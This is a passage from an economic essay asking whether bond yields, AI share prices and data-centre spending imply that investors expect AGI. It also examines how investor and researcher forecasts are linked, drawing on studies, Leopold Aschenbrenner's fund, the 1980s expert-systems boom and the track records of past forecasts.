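That doesn't prove that investors had ruled AGI out. Nobody can observe impatience directly. If it were 0.5% instead of 1%, the model would give 2.5% with no chance of AGI. It would also give 2.5% with a 20% chance of AGI if impatience were 0.25% and ordinary growth were 1.5%. Economists' estimates of both impatience and ordinary growth differ by more than this.

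A 50% chance of explosive growth within ten years is much harder to reconcile with the same yield, because ordinary growth and impatience would together have to add only about 0.2% a year, which hardly anyone expects. So real yields are fairly good evidence that bond investors as a group put the chance below 50%, but very poor evidence of whether they put it at 5% or 20%. Yields are also weak evidence of whether investors expect AGI that would raise growth only modestly.

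Comparing bonds of different lengths doesn't get around the problem, because long bonds usually pay more anyway to make up for their larger price swings. In the example, AGI has no effect before year ten, so the ten-year rate stays at 3.0% and the 30-year rate is 0.7 percentage points higher. The real gap in late 2025 was also about 0.7 points, but it was wider in 2012, when almost nobody in the bond market was thinking about AGI.

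Ordinary events have also moved real yields by far more than a 20% chance of AGI would. The 30-year real yield rose from below zero at the end of 2021 to about 2.5% in October 2023. More than half of the rise came before OpenAI released ChatGPT, while the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates to fight inflation.

Professional forecasters can explain higher rates without AGI. In its outlook for 2026, Deutsche Bank expected the yield on ordinary ten-year Treasury bonds to end the year at 4.45%, because the interest rate that keeps the economy in balance was rising and investors were again demanding extra yield for holding long bonds. Expectations of AI-driven growth could be part of why the balancing rate was rising, but so could government deficits.

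### Yields around model releases

To separate the effect of AI on bonds from other influences, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied in 2025 how long-term yields moved around major language model releases. They looked at models that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek released in 2023 and 2024, and measured the change in yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 trading days after it. The wide window allows for leaks and for the time investors need to work out what a model can do.

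Yields fell, though they should have risen if the releases had made AGI seem closer. According to Björkegren's account of the study, the declines add up to 1.5 percentage points, against an average long-term yield of about 4.25%. In Andrews and Farboodi's model, this corresponds to a fall of three percentage points in the yearly chance of either extreme outcome (limitless abundance or the end of humanity), or a fall of 0.6 to three points in expected growth. Yet over the same period, the average forecaster on Metaculus, a prediction website, was moving their predicted date for AGI closer.

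The first interpretation is hard to believe. For the yearly chance to drop by three points, investors must have begun 2023 with a yearly chance of at least 3%, which compounds to at least 26% over ten years. Bond investors would have to have taken AGI very seriously when ChatGPT was a few weeks old, then grown steadily less worried as the models improved. A fall of 0.6 points in expected growth is more plausible, but it would be an odd response to a technology that most economists expect to help growth.

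Andrews and Farboodi had included almost only closed models, which customers can use but not download. Björkegren repeated the exercise and added open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run, from companies including Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. His sample has 47 releases between late 2022 and August 2025, 24 of them closed and 23 open.

| Releases | Typical change in long-term yields over the window |
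|---|---|
| Closed | Down about 0.1 percentage points |
| Open-weight | Up about 0.1 percentage points |
| All 47 | About zero |

Björkegren therefore confirmed the original result for closed models, but found no clear cumulative effect once he counted open models as well. Corporate bonds showed the same pattern. Inflation-protected bonds showed a weaker one, so some of the movement in ordinary bond yields must have come from expectations of inflation.

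He also checked whether other differences between the releases might explain the pattern. The model's quality made little difference, and neither did how far it lagged behind the best model or, for open models, whether a Chinese company had made it. Metaculus forecasts of AGI moved by similar amounts around open and closed releases, so the opposite movements in yields are unlikely to reflect opposite news about when AGI will arrive.

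The difference might instead come from who benefits. Björkegren suggests that open models could spread the gains more widely, or lead ordinary companies to borrow to build their own computing systems, which would push rates up. But he accepts that open and closed models may happen to have been released under different market conditions. The method assumes that companies' choice of release dates is unrelated to anything else that moves bond prices.

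The results depend heavily on that assumption because there are so many releases. Each window covers 31 trading days, and the period contains only about 700, so a day falls inside two windows on average. Björkegren's regressions allow for the overlap by assuming that the effects of different releases add up. The effects are also small compared with daily movements in long-term yields, which sometimes reach 0.1 points. His most reliable finding is that yields behaved differently around the two kinds of release. The rise around open models was harder to distinguish from the general trend.

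### Would believers move the bond market?

Perhaps yields don't reflect AGI because few bond investors have any opinion about it. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models how households would behave if they shared AI forecasters' timelines, but admits that they probably don't. The average household may pay little attention to AI and expect the economy to continue much as before.

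One reply is that a market doesn't need everyone to be informed, because people who know better can profit from a wrong price until it is corrected. This argument is weaker for bonds than for a start-up. Suppose investors with a tenth of the money give AGI a 50% chance and the rest give it none. If the price reflects the average belief, weighted by money, it will imply a 5% chance, and the 30-year rate in the example will be 3.2%. The same believers could easily buy every share in a private AI company, so its price could reflect their beliefs alone.

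Investors who expect AGI could try to have more influence by selling bonds short. Suppose the market ignores AGI and a trader is sure that the right probability is 20%. If everyone else comes to agree with her, the price of the 30-year bond will fall by about 20%. That is a good profit within a year, but over five years it is only roughly 4% a year before costs. Meanwhile, if yields fell by one percentage point for an ordinary reason, the bond's price would rise by about 35%. Her clients would probably withdraw their money long before she could prove herself right.

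To profit from being right about AGI, a trader also needs other people to change their minds while the money is still useful to her. If AGI brings limitless abundance, her profit will hardly matter, and if it brings extinction, she won't be alive to spend it. A trader who has to report results every quarter can therefore believe AGI will arrive by 2036 and still have good reason not to trade on that belief.

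These difficulties explain why yields might not reflect the views of a well-informed minority, but they don't explain how the market as a whole could expect AGI without yields rising. If most savers expected to be hundreds of times richer by the 2050s, they would save less now, which would push rates up without any special trading strategy.

### What if the gains are unequal?

The basic model assumes that everyone gets richer together. If AGI instead makes its owners rich and leaves other people without work, bond buyers may have more reason to save.

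Suppose there is a 20% chance that AGI will leave bond buyers spending half as much in year 30 as they otherwise would. An extra dollar would then be worth twice as much to them, so they would pay more for bonds today, and the 30-year real rate would fall from 3.0% to about 2.4%. The same 20% chance of AGI can produce a rate of 3.7% or 2.4%, depending on whether bond buyers think AGI would make them richer or poorer.

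Yields may have fallen around the release of closed models because investors thought those models would enrich a few companies at everyone else's expense. Björkegren mentions a similar possibility, but no one has tested it by asking bond investors what they expect for themselves.

Maresca shows that inequality can also push interest rates up by a surprisingly large amount. In his model, AI takes over all human work on the day it arrives, and the income from that work goes to households in proportion to the capital they own at the time. Every household therefore tries to own more capital before that day, though they can't all increase their shares.

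In this model, a rush to save raises interest rates because capital, unlike bonds, gives its owners a claim on AI labour. People will lend money instead of buying capital only if the interest is high enough to make up for the lost claim. Meanwhile, the extra capital earns less from ordinary production. One-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% when AI labour doesn't depend on wealth.

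Maresca's other assumptions are close to those in the worked example: logarithmic utility, 1% impatience, and growth of 1.8% before AGI and 30% afterwards. He took the probabilities of AGI from Metaculus and from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Real one-year rates have been far below 10%, so either most savers don't share those probabilities or they don't expect wealth to buy a share of AI in this way. We can't tell which from the rates, though the first explanation would be enough to account for them.

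Whether unequal gains raise or lower interest rates seems to depend on whether people can buy something that protects them. If owning capital secures a place in the new economy, people will want capital and avoid bonds, which would raise rates. If nothing they can buy does that, they may save in any form available, including bonds, which would lower rates.

### AI shares as insurance

Shares in AI companies are the obvious protection against losing income to AI. An office worker who fears that AI will take her job can buy them so that she has more money if it does. She may buy them even if she thinks AGI is unlikely and expects to lose a little on average, as she does with home insurance.

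*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) models this demand. In the model, when the singularity comes, total spending in the economy rises by 50%, but the typical investor's share of it halves, so she has 25% less to spend. Dividends from AI companies rise 3.2-fold and those from other companies 1.2-fold. AI shares therefore pay out most when she most needs the money.

Chen assumes that investors dislike risk quite strongly, so a 25% fall in their spending makes an extra dollar about three times as valuable to them. Under this assumption, even a 1% chance of a singularity in each period makes AI shares cost about twice as much as other shares relative to their dividends. Someone who attributed the high price to expected profits alone would greatly overestimate how likely investors thought AGI was.

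The break-even probability can depend heavily on how much an investor values a dollar in a world with AGI. In the earlier example, an AI company valued at $1 trillion had to double in value within five years to give an investor the 15% a year she required. The company would be worth $10 trillion with AGI and $0.5 trillion without it, so she needed a 16% chance of AGI. If she valued a dollar three times as highly in a world with AGI as in one without it, she would need only about 6%. If she expected AGI to make her twice as rich anyway, and valued a dollar half as highly there, she would need about 27%.

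Investors hedge only because they can't buy everything that would gain from AGI. Founders hold much of the valuable stock, and some of the companies that will profit don't exist yet. If ordinary investors could buy all of it, Chen's model implies that most of the premium would disappear. The risk of extinction also reduces the premium, because a hedge is worthless if nobody survives to benefit from it.

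Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the paper's preface, and AI agents generated the rest from his outline. He says that one of its propositions is wrong as written, but it concerns whether investors would want to block AI development, so the error doesn't undermine the argument about share prices. The model only shows that hedging could double the price of AI shares under certain assumptions. It doesn't show that anyone is buying them as a hedge.

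### What AI share prices need to assume

Fast earnings growth is a simpler explanation than AGI for expensive technology shares. Langer (2025), in *Deutsche Bank*, quotes a report by the bank's analysts Adrian Cox and Stefan Abrudan. They put the premium on technology shares at about 60% relative to earnings, and considered it justified because technology companies' earnings were growing more than 20 percentage points a year faster than those of other companies. At that pace, earnings growth would make up for the premium in about three years.

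The same extracts show that investors were paying much more for private labs relative to their sales. OpenAI was valued at 38 times its yearly sales and Anthropic at 44 times, compared with 22 for Nvidia, 12 for Microsoft and 3.5 for Amazon. The labs were growing faster, which justifies part of the difference. But at the end of 2025, their valuations were more likely than Amazon's to include a large bet on AGI.

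Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. On the next trading day, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15% and SoftBank's rose 2%, but Nvidia's fell 2%, according to Fortune (2026). Nvidia's shares had also fallen, by 0.3%, when Huang made a similar claim in March. Fortune concluded that investors either didn't believe him or had already priced in AGI.

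Investors may also have learned nothing new. Huang was offering an opinion about models that everyone could already use, and the AI critic Gary Marcus pointed out that Huang had a financial incentive to call them AGI. Share prices should react to surprises, and it isn't very surprising that a chip seller is enthusiastic about AI. CoreWeave's jump is harder to explain this way, but investors had been worried about its debt for months, so even a small improvement in its prospects could have moved its shares a long way.

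### Deutsche Bank's "money" and "science"

Deutsche Bank has also tried to compare investors and researchers directly. *How likely is AGI in the next five years?*, a post by Petrova on the website Product Hunt, describes a report by the bank that contrasted two probabilities of AGI within five years. The bank based the "money" probability on the trillions of dollars going into data centres, chips and servers, and the "science" probability on research papers and models of AI development.

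Petrova puts the science figure at 20% but gives no number for the money figure, saying only that investors seem to be betting that AGI is inevitable. Her post doesn't explain how the bank calculated either figure, so the contrast is much less precise than it sounds.

The 20% is at least plausible, since it is close to one reading of the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 20% chance by 2031. But on other readings of the same survey, the chance doesn't reach 20% until the late 2040s, and the forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel implied about 20% by 2039. A single "science" figure requires choosing one of these or averaging forecasts of different things.

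According to the Deutsche Bank extracts that Langer published, spending on AI data centres could reach $4 trillion by 2030. Like a company's valuation, that total implies a minimum chance of AGI only when combined with estimates of what the data centres would be worth with and without it. If they would be worth $20 trillion with AGI and $1 trillion without it, in today's money, the spending makes sense only if the chance of AGI is at least 16%. If they would be worth more than $4 trillion without AGI, the spending makes sense even if there is no chance of AGI.

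David Cahn of Sequoia had drawn a very similar contrast in his 2025 essay *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*. He asked readers to imagine one probability of AGI implied by total spending on data centres and another implied by scientists' reasoning, and said the two were moving apart, though he gave no numbers for either. He wrote that spending was rising while GPT-5 had brought only incremental progress and several prominent researchers had moved their timelines later.

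Cahn's argument that markets imply a high probability of AGI depends on his claim that only AGI could justify the investments companies were proposing for the next decade. A reader who commented on the essay objected that world output is about $110 trillion a year, so AI agents that raised productivity by just 3% would add more than $3 trillion a year without AGI. The objection is fair, though the companies that build data centres would collect only part of that gain.

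Cahn thought Microsoft and Amazon were mainly trying to sell existing AI, while Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave were spending on a scale that only a bet on AGI could explain. A single probability of AGI inferred from their combined spending would average companies that may be betting on AGI with others that probably aren't.

Deutsche Bank later estimated the time and equipment needed to train AGI. According to Interfax's *В Deutsche Bank считают, что лучшие ИИ-модели к 2030 году будут "суперинтеллектом"*, a Russian account of an October 2026 report by Cox, the bank defined AGI as AI that can compete with people in some areas, though not all. It estimated that existing American AI infrastructure could train such a system in about four years. Training it in four months would take 7.8 million of Nvidia's newest chips, 26 gigawatts of power and $900 billion. By the 2030s, the equipment might cost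 $200 billion.

The bank's view of what comes after AGI is less clear. Interfax's report begins with the prediction that the best models will have the qualities of superintelligence by 2030. But Taiwan's United Daily News, citing MarketWatch, says the bank's basic view is that superintelligence is impossible because of fundamental limits on how fast AI systems can run.

The cost estimates cover what AGI might require, but they don't measure how likely anyone thinks it is. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend $725 billion in 2026, which is close to the bank's $900 billion. But much of that spending pays for serving existing customers, and even a company that could afford to train AGI might be buying the same chips to run a search engine.

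## Do investors and researchers form their views independently?

If investors got their views about AGI from researchers, agreement between the two groups is only slightly stronger evidence than the opinion of one group. Setting "money" against "science" treats them as independent sources.

Suppose you think AGI has a 20% chance of arriving within ten years. You also think a well-informed group would be optimistic 60% of the time if AGI were that close, and 20% of the time if it weren't. Hearing that researchers are optimistic should raise your estimate to 43%. Hearing that investors are optimistic too should then raise it to 69% if they reached that view independently, but leave it at 43% if they copied the researchers. If there is an even chance that they copied, your estimate should rise only to 50%.

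It also matters which researchers investors know, because an investor who talks only to lab staff may agree with every researcher she has met but disagree with most researchers in the field.

### How researchers' views reach investors

Sequoia Capital thanked ten people for reviewing drafts of its essay announcing AGI. Six of them worked at the two leading labs: Dan Roberts, Noam Brown, Isa Fulford and Nick Turley at OpenAI, and Sholto Douglas and Ben Mann at Anthropic. The others included Harrison Chase, who runs the agent software company LangChain; Michelle Bailhe, a partner at Sequoia; and Phil Duan, possibly the Tesla Autopilot engineer listed in The Org's *Phil Duan*. None of these nine worked mainly at a university. The essay recommended OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as AI researchers that a company could "hire", so six reviewers were reading about their employers' products.

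Thanking a reviewer doesn't show that he agreed with the essay or changed it. Sequoia doesn't seem to have taken its definition of AGI from researchers either. According to the essay, the firm had asked some leading researchers for a definition years earlier, and they replied that they each had their own and would know AGI when they saw it.

Roberts probably had more influence than the others. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Researcher Dan Roberts on What Physics Can Teach Us About AI* describes him as the firm's former AI Fellow. According to an unofficial Chinese transcript, Roger's Note's *九年內實現AGI?* (2025), when he returned to speak at Sequoia's 2025 conference, the host said he had been pressing the case for reasoning models for about three years and mentioned having learned a lot from him. Reasoning later became one of the three ingredients in Sequoia's definition. By then OpenAI had released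 a reasoning model, so the firm could also judge the idea by using it. Roberts expected scaling to level off for economic reasons and new ideas to become more important.

Sequoia's annual conference gives its partners and founders many more such contacts. More than 150 founders and researchers attended in April 2026, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Boris Cherny of Anthropic. Andrej Karpathy also attended, six months after saying that agents able to work like an employee were about a decade away. Investors at these events hear some disagreement, but mostly among people who build AI professionally.

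### Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund

Some researchers become investors. Igor Babuschkin left xAI in August 2025 to start a venture capital firm, according to Fortune (2026). The best-documented case is Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling future AI systems at OpenAI until the company fired him in April 2024. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay arguing that more computing power and data were rapidly moving language models towards AGI. He also launched a hedge fund of the same name, which invested mainly in listed companies. Its first backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe.

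The ideas in Aschenbrenner's essay came largely from the labs. An AI governance expert quoted in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025) said that he had packaged "common wisdom inside frontier AI labs" well. Sholto Douglas, one of Sequoia's reviewers, is Aschenbrenner's friend and former roommate and had discussed the essay with him. Sequoia's and Aschenbrenner's optimistic views are therefore not fully independent, because they partly reflect the same conversations.

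Other investors then relied on Aschenbrenner's judgement. In January 2025, AI shares fell after DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. Graham Duncan, who invests in Aschenbrenner's fund and advises it, told Goldman that a large technology fund had reportedly held back from selling after an analyst said, "Leopold says it's fine." Duncan has an interest in telling this story, but it illustrates how a former researcher's opinion can influence the decisions of a fund he doesn't run.

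*The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) describes how the fund grew to $45 billion at its peak and then nearly collapsed in July 2026. The fund had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own. Even at the lower ratio, a 17% fall in the shares it held would lose it about 67% of its own money. It lost 67% that month and sold most of its listed shares to the investment firm Citadel to repay its lenders.

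Aschenbrenner kept his beliefs after the losses. On 24 November he told investors to expect "full-on superintelligence" in 2028 (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence’ in 2028*). About half of the fund's remaining $10 billion was in Anthropic (*Mega-bulish für die Anthropic-Aktie*, in German). That summer he had married Avital Balwit, Dario Amodei's chief of staff at Anthropic. He has better access to lab staff than almost any other investor, and also more reason to hope they are right.

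Most investors have not simply adopted the labs' views. Aschenbrenner wrote that the gap between AI labs and markets was the widest since ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important*. He described spending half his day with finance people who thought AI was finished and the other half with people in San Francisco who expected models to take their jobs within a year.

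Their revenue forecasts also differ widely. IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* reports that analysts expected Anthropic to earn about $130 billion in revenue in 2027. In his more optimistic scenario, Aschenbrenner expected its annualized revenue to reach $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027, 15 times the current level. If revenue grew to that level at a constant percentage rate over 12 months, it would total about $410 billion for the year, roughly three times the analysts' figure.

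Still, some people act on what Aschenbrenner writes. Shares in SharonAI, a small company that rents out computing power, rose more than 50% after the letter circulated, according to Hindustan Times. NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* reports that his fund held over $440 million of the shares at the end of September, before the price fell sharply in October. If the fund still owned them in November, Aschenbrenner profited from other investors' trust in his forecast, whether or not it was right.

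### How money reaches researchers

Labs usually pay their researchers partly in shares. Anthropic's shares touched $73.85 on 25 November and closed at $91.88 two days later, so an employee with 20,000 of them would have gained about $360,000 on paper. She can't sell until the restrictions on early holders lapse, so until then she has a reason to hope that other people remain optimistic about AI.

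University researchers also take jobs at companies, sometimes while keeping their university posts. The physicist Alex Lupsasca joined OpenAI's science team while remaining a professor at Vanderbilt, according to Axios' *OpenAI hires black hole physicist in broader science push* (2025). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas at Austin spent two years at OpenAI. A survey that sorts people into "academic" and "industry" can miss such connections.

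Researchers who never work for a lab may still depend on one for computing power. Aschenbrenner's 28 employees were using AI at a rate of about $20 million a year, or roughly $700,000 each. Few university departments could pay that much to use finished models, let alone train their own. Their researchers can study smaller models, which may make them too sceptical about what larger ones can do, or ask a lab for access, which may make them reluctant to criticise it.

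### Does financial interest change forecasts?

If lab staff expect AGI sooner than other researchers, owning shares in their lab is only one possible reason. They also see results before the public does, and people who already expected AGI soon are more likely to apply for jobs at labs.

| Explanation | When a researcher joins a lab | When she sells her shares | When the lab publishes its results |
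|---|---|---|---|
| Financial interest | Her forecast moves earlier as her shares become valuable | Her forecast moves later | Outsiders have no special reason to agree with her |
| Unpublished results | Her forecast moves earlier once she sees them | No change | Outsiders' forecasts move towards hers |
| Selection | She already expected AGI soon | No change | Outsiders have no special reason to agree with her |

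Nobody appears to have tracked a group of researchers closely enough to fill in this table with real forecasts, but there are some hints in individual careers. A former colleague told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had previewed the themes of his essay in a talk to OpenAI's staff, so he held these views before he had a fund to promote. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an exit agreement, though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. He still forecast AGI within a few years after leaving. Money can't easily explain his forecast, but he had also seen the lab's work from the inside.

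A survey from before investors took much interest in AGI gives better evidence for selection. Seth Baum and colleagues questioned 21 people at AGI-09, a 2009 conference for researchers trying to build AGI. Eleven were academics, and 17 were actively doing AI research. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports their median dates for a machine that could pass a Turing test, which requires it to pass for a human in conversation, as 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%.

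AI Impacts thinks these attendees were probably highly selected for optimism, since few other people would have come. Large share grants can't have caused their optimism, because hardly anyone was offering them for this work. Money could still have an effect today, since a lab with billions of dollars to spend can hire many more optimists, give them a public platform and make it costly for them to change their minds.

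METR, which saw Anthropic's private data, also found that progress there had nearly doubled in pace, so the staff's optimism can't come entirely from owning shares in the company. They may still be too optimistic about where the acceleration will lead.

### Would more money bring AGI closer?

Investors' optimism about AGI may help bring it about sooner by leading them to pay for data centres.

When Baum and colleagues asked AGI-09 attendees to imagine $100 billion of extra funding, the attendees moved their dates for AGI by only a few years. Some saw $1 billion instead because of a typo, but even that would have been a huge sum for the field in 2009. A strong majority thought the most promising designs would combine several approaches. Nobody yet knew how to do this, and more funding can't guarantee that someone will work it out.

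Computing power plays a much bigger role in estimates from the era of large language models. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found that better methods had halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, but that growth in computing power had contributed even more to the models' improvement.

Aschenbrenner's letter implies a similar answer. According to 晓静 (2026), in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, a Chinese report on the letter, he estimates that progress in algorithms is now two to three times as fast as before, and that overall progress, allowing for computing power, is 1.5 to 2 times as fast. If computing power has kept growing at its old rate and the two contributions simply add up, both ends of his range imply that computing power used to supply half of the progress:

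0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5, and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

If AGI would be 16 years away at the old rate of progress, and investors stopped paying for any growth in computing power, the rate would halve and AGI would be 32 years away. That effect is far larger than the one the AGI-09 attendees expected from $100 billion, though a halt to growth is also a more drastic change than a single payment.

These figures deserve some caution. Aschenbrenner's fund has made large bets on electricity and computing capacity (Fortune, 2026), so he benefits if people think computing power is essential. The two contributions also overlap, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms. METR estimates that AI-assisted research accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration, but this research still depends on money because the AI needs computing power. In September 2026, Anthropic's own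 use of Claude took up about 15% of its computing power.

In 2009, extra funding would mostly have paid for human researchers, who take years to train. A lab can now spend the money almost immediately on more copies of an AI assistant. This brings AGI closer only if the field needs faster work on existing methods or on finding new ones. Yann LeCun could accept every figure above and still think most of the money is speeding up work on the wrong methods.

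### Forecasts that attract money

Sociologists have studied how technological forecasts help produce the results they describe. In *Promising Technology* (1993), Harro van Lente showed how a promise can turn into a requirement. Researchers say a technology is possible and describe what they would need to build it. Once funders accept this, the researchers have to deliver, and competitors feel they must join in to avoid falling behind. Chipmakers treated Moore's law, the forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, much like a requirement. They planned their spending to keep up with it, which helped it stay true.

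*The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), a review by Borup, Brown, Konrad and van Lente, describes expectations as a way for scientists, companies and funders to coordinate before anyone knows whether a technology will work. It also discusses evidence that researchers are often less certain about their work than people slightly further from it, because the researchers see the difficulties. AI fits this pattern only partly, because university researchers tend to be more doubtful than investors, but many of the most confident people work inside the AI labs.

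The economic sociologist Jens Beckert argues in *Imagined Futures* (2016) that when nobody can calculate the odds, investors act on convincing stories about the future. He calls these "fictional expectations", though he doesn't mean that the stories are false. An investor can't look up the chance of AGI by 2036, so she needs some account of how it might happen before she can put a number into her financial model.

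Scaling suits this process unusually well because it ties predicted progress to spending. A lab can tell investors roughly how much computing power its next model needs and how much better the model should be. The AGI-09 attendees were optimistic too, but they thought even $100 billion would bring AGI only a few years sooner, which gave investors little reason to pay.

The sociologists' account can be made to fit almost any outcome, because it can attribute funding to a promise and withdrawal to disappointment with that promise. One fair test is whether bold forecasts affect funding after controlling for revenue and the measured performance of models. If they don't, that would count against the account. The investors who lowered their valuation of Anthropic by a quarter after seeing its finances in October behaved as we would expect if forecasts had no such effect. The rise in SharonAI's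 shares after Aschenbrenner's letter fits the sociologists' account better, though SharonAI was a small company.

Lab leaders also regularly publish views that drive money away, which may be a sign that they don't form their views to please investors. Amodei and Sam Altman called for a slower pace in September, and their comments added to investors' worries about AI, according to NDTV Profit. Amodei published a second essay on the subject in late November, within two weeks of Anthropic's listing. His warnings may also persuade people that the technology is extraordinarily powerful, but an executive who only wanted to attract capital would probably have waited until the shares had settled.

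## Whose forecasts have held up better?

Nobody can yet score either group's AGI forecasts in a way everyone would accept. Under Sequoia's loose definition, AGI has already arrived, so the researchers who expected it in the 2040s were wrong, but they were forecasting something much harder to achieve. Even the 2030 forecast, the top answer in the 2025 Cerebral Valley poll, may never be settled, because OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on the expert committee that was supposed to decide whether AGI had been reached.

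Some old AGI forecasts can already be judged. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and he was wrong. But most forecasts by people who now work or invest in AI are for dates that are still years away. For now, researchers' and investors' records can only be compared on nearer-term outcomes, such as test scores, revenue and share prices, and on earlier periods when investment and research opinion diverged.

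### Expert systems in the 1980s

Expert systems were programs that applied hundreds or thousands of rules that programmers had collected from human specialists. The best known, XCON, worked out which components belonged in each customer's order at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Other companies wanted the same, and by 1985 corporations around the world were spending more than $1 billion a year on AI. Investors funded start-ups that sold expert systems or Lisp machines, the specialised computers that ran them.

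At AAAI's 1984 conference, a panel of researchers discussed whether the AI boom would end badly. Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which, within five years, the big American and Japanese government programmes and every start-up failed, and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. Roger Schank, also of Yale, shared the worry, though he had founded an AI company himself.

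The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987, when ordinary workstations could run the same software for much less. Expert systems also proved expensive to maintain, because somebody had to revise the rules whenever the business changed, and they failed on cases the rules didn't cover. By the end of 1993, more than 300 AI companies had closed, gone bankrupt or been acquired.

McDermott's warning was a good one, but researchers were on both sides. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who had done as much as anyone to develop expert systems, co-founded two of the start-ups and co-wrote a book urging America to keep up with Japan's spending. The investors were mostly betting on useful business software rather than AGI. XCON was useful, but they were wrong about how easily one success would spread to other kinds of work. A fund could make the same mistake today, whatever it believes about AGI, by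 assuming that AI's success in programming will extend to every profession.

### The first backers of DeepMind and OpenAI

DeepMind is the usual example of investors anticipating AI progress better than researchers. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010 to build general intelligence. Peter Thiel and his venture firm, Founders Fund, invested about £1.4 million of its first £2 million in funding. Google bought the company in January 2014 for between $400 million and $650 million, according to news reports.

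OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges from Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Reid Hoffman and others, though donors gave only about $130 million. In 2019 it created a company that could take investment, and Khosla Ventures put in $50 million and Microsoft $1 billion.

Most researchers thought AGI was far off. In 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed the 100 most cited authors in AI, and 29 replied. The median respondent saw a 50% chance that by 2050 a machine could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

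DeepMind's backers made money within four years, when Google bought the company, but this doesn't prove the researchers wrong, because 2050 is still a long way off. Some backers of AI labs weren't trying to make money. Musk said in 2014 that he had invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on AI, and OpenAI's first donors had no shares to sell.

Founders Fund also backed Vicarious, a Californian company founded in 2010 to build software that thinks like a person. Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos invested too. Vicarious raised well over $100 million, and in 2022 Alphabet bought most of it for about $100 million. People who admire the early investors' foresight rarely mention Vicarious. If 100 investors each back a different far-fetched technology, and each technology has a 3% chance of success, about three will succeed. Those three investors will appear to have had foresight, even if they knew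 no more than the other 97. A fair test of foresight would need a list of every company that was trying to build AGI in the 2010s, drawn up before anyone could tell which ones would do well.

### Researchers on test scores and milestones

AI researchers' recent forecasts have more often been too cautious than too bold, at least about what AI can do on a computer. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave about a 9% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave about 2%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated scores on three other AI benchmarks, but the experts were closer each time, so their knowledge of the field helped somewhat.

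The institute has since concluded that the median expert on its standing panel is substantially underestimating benchmark progress. One of its examples is LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming contest problems. At its release in June 2025, the best model solved none of the hardest problems without outside tools. Models have since improved on it faster than the median expert expected.

Even the optimists at the AGI-09 conference were too cautious when they gave a machine a 50% chance of passing the Turing test by 2040. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had participants talk for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was told to play a character. The participants picked the model as the human 73% of the time. The test was short, but it was the kind Alan Turing had in mind.

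The AI Impacts surveys are harder to score. In 2016, respondents gave AI a 50% chance of translating as well as a fluent amateur by 2024, and a 50% chance of writing a good high-school history essay by 2026. Chatbots could do both by 2023. But with good forecasts, events should happen before their 50% dates about half the time, so these early arrivals don't by themselves show that the respondents were wrong. Only a large set of forecasts could show whether too many events came early.

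The date by which surveyed AI researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and another five years earlier in 2024. A well-calibrated forecaster revises often but shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next revision. Two shifts in the same direction suggest that the researchers were catching up with events, though two revisions aren't many.

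Grace and colleagues found that 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey had later dates in the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Taken at face value, this means researchers decided they had been too optimistic about particular tasks while their date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier. The later dates may partly reflect disagreement about what counts as success, because the survey kept every task from 2016, including any that AI could arguably do already.

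### The Cerebral Valley audience on revenue and share prices

The 2025 Cerebral Valley poll is the closest thing to a set of investor forecasts with a deadline, though founders outnumbered investors in the audience. The median respondent expected OpenAI's annualised revenue to be $30 billion at the end of 2026. That measure is a projection rather than money received. OpenAI combines its active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times.

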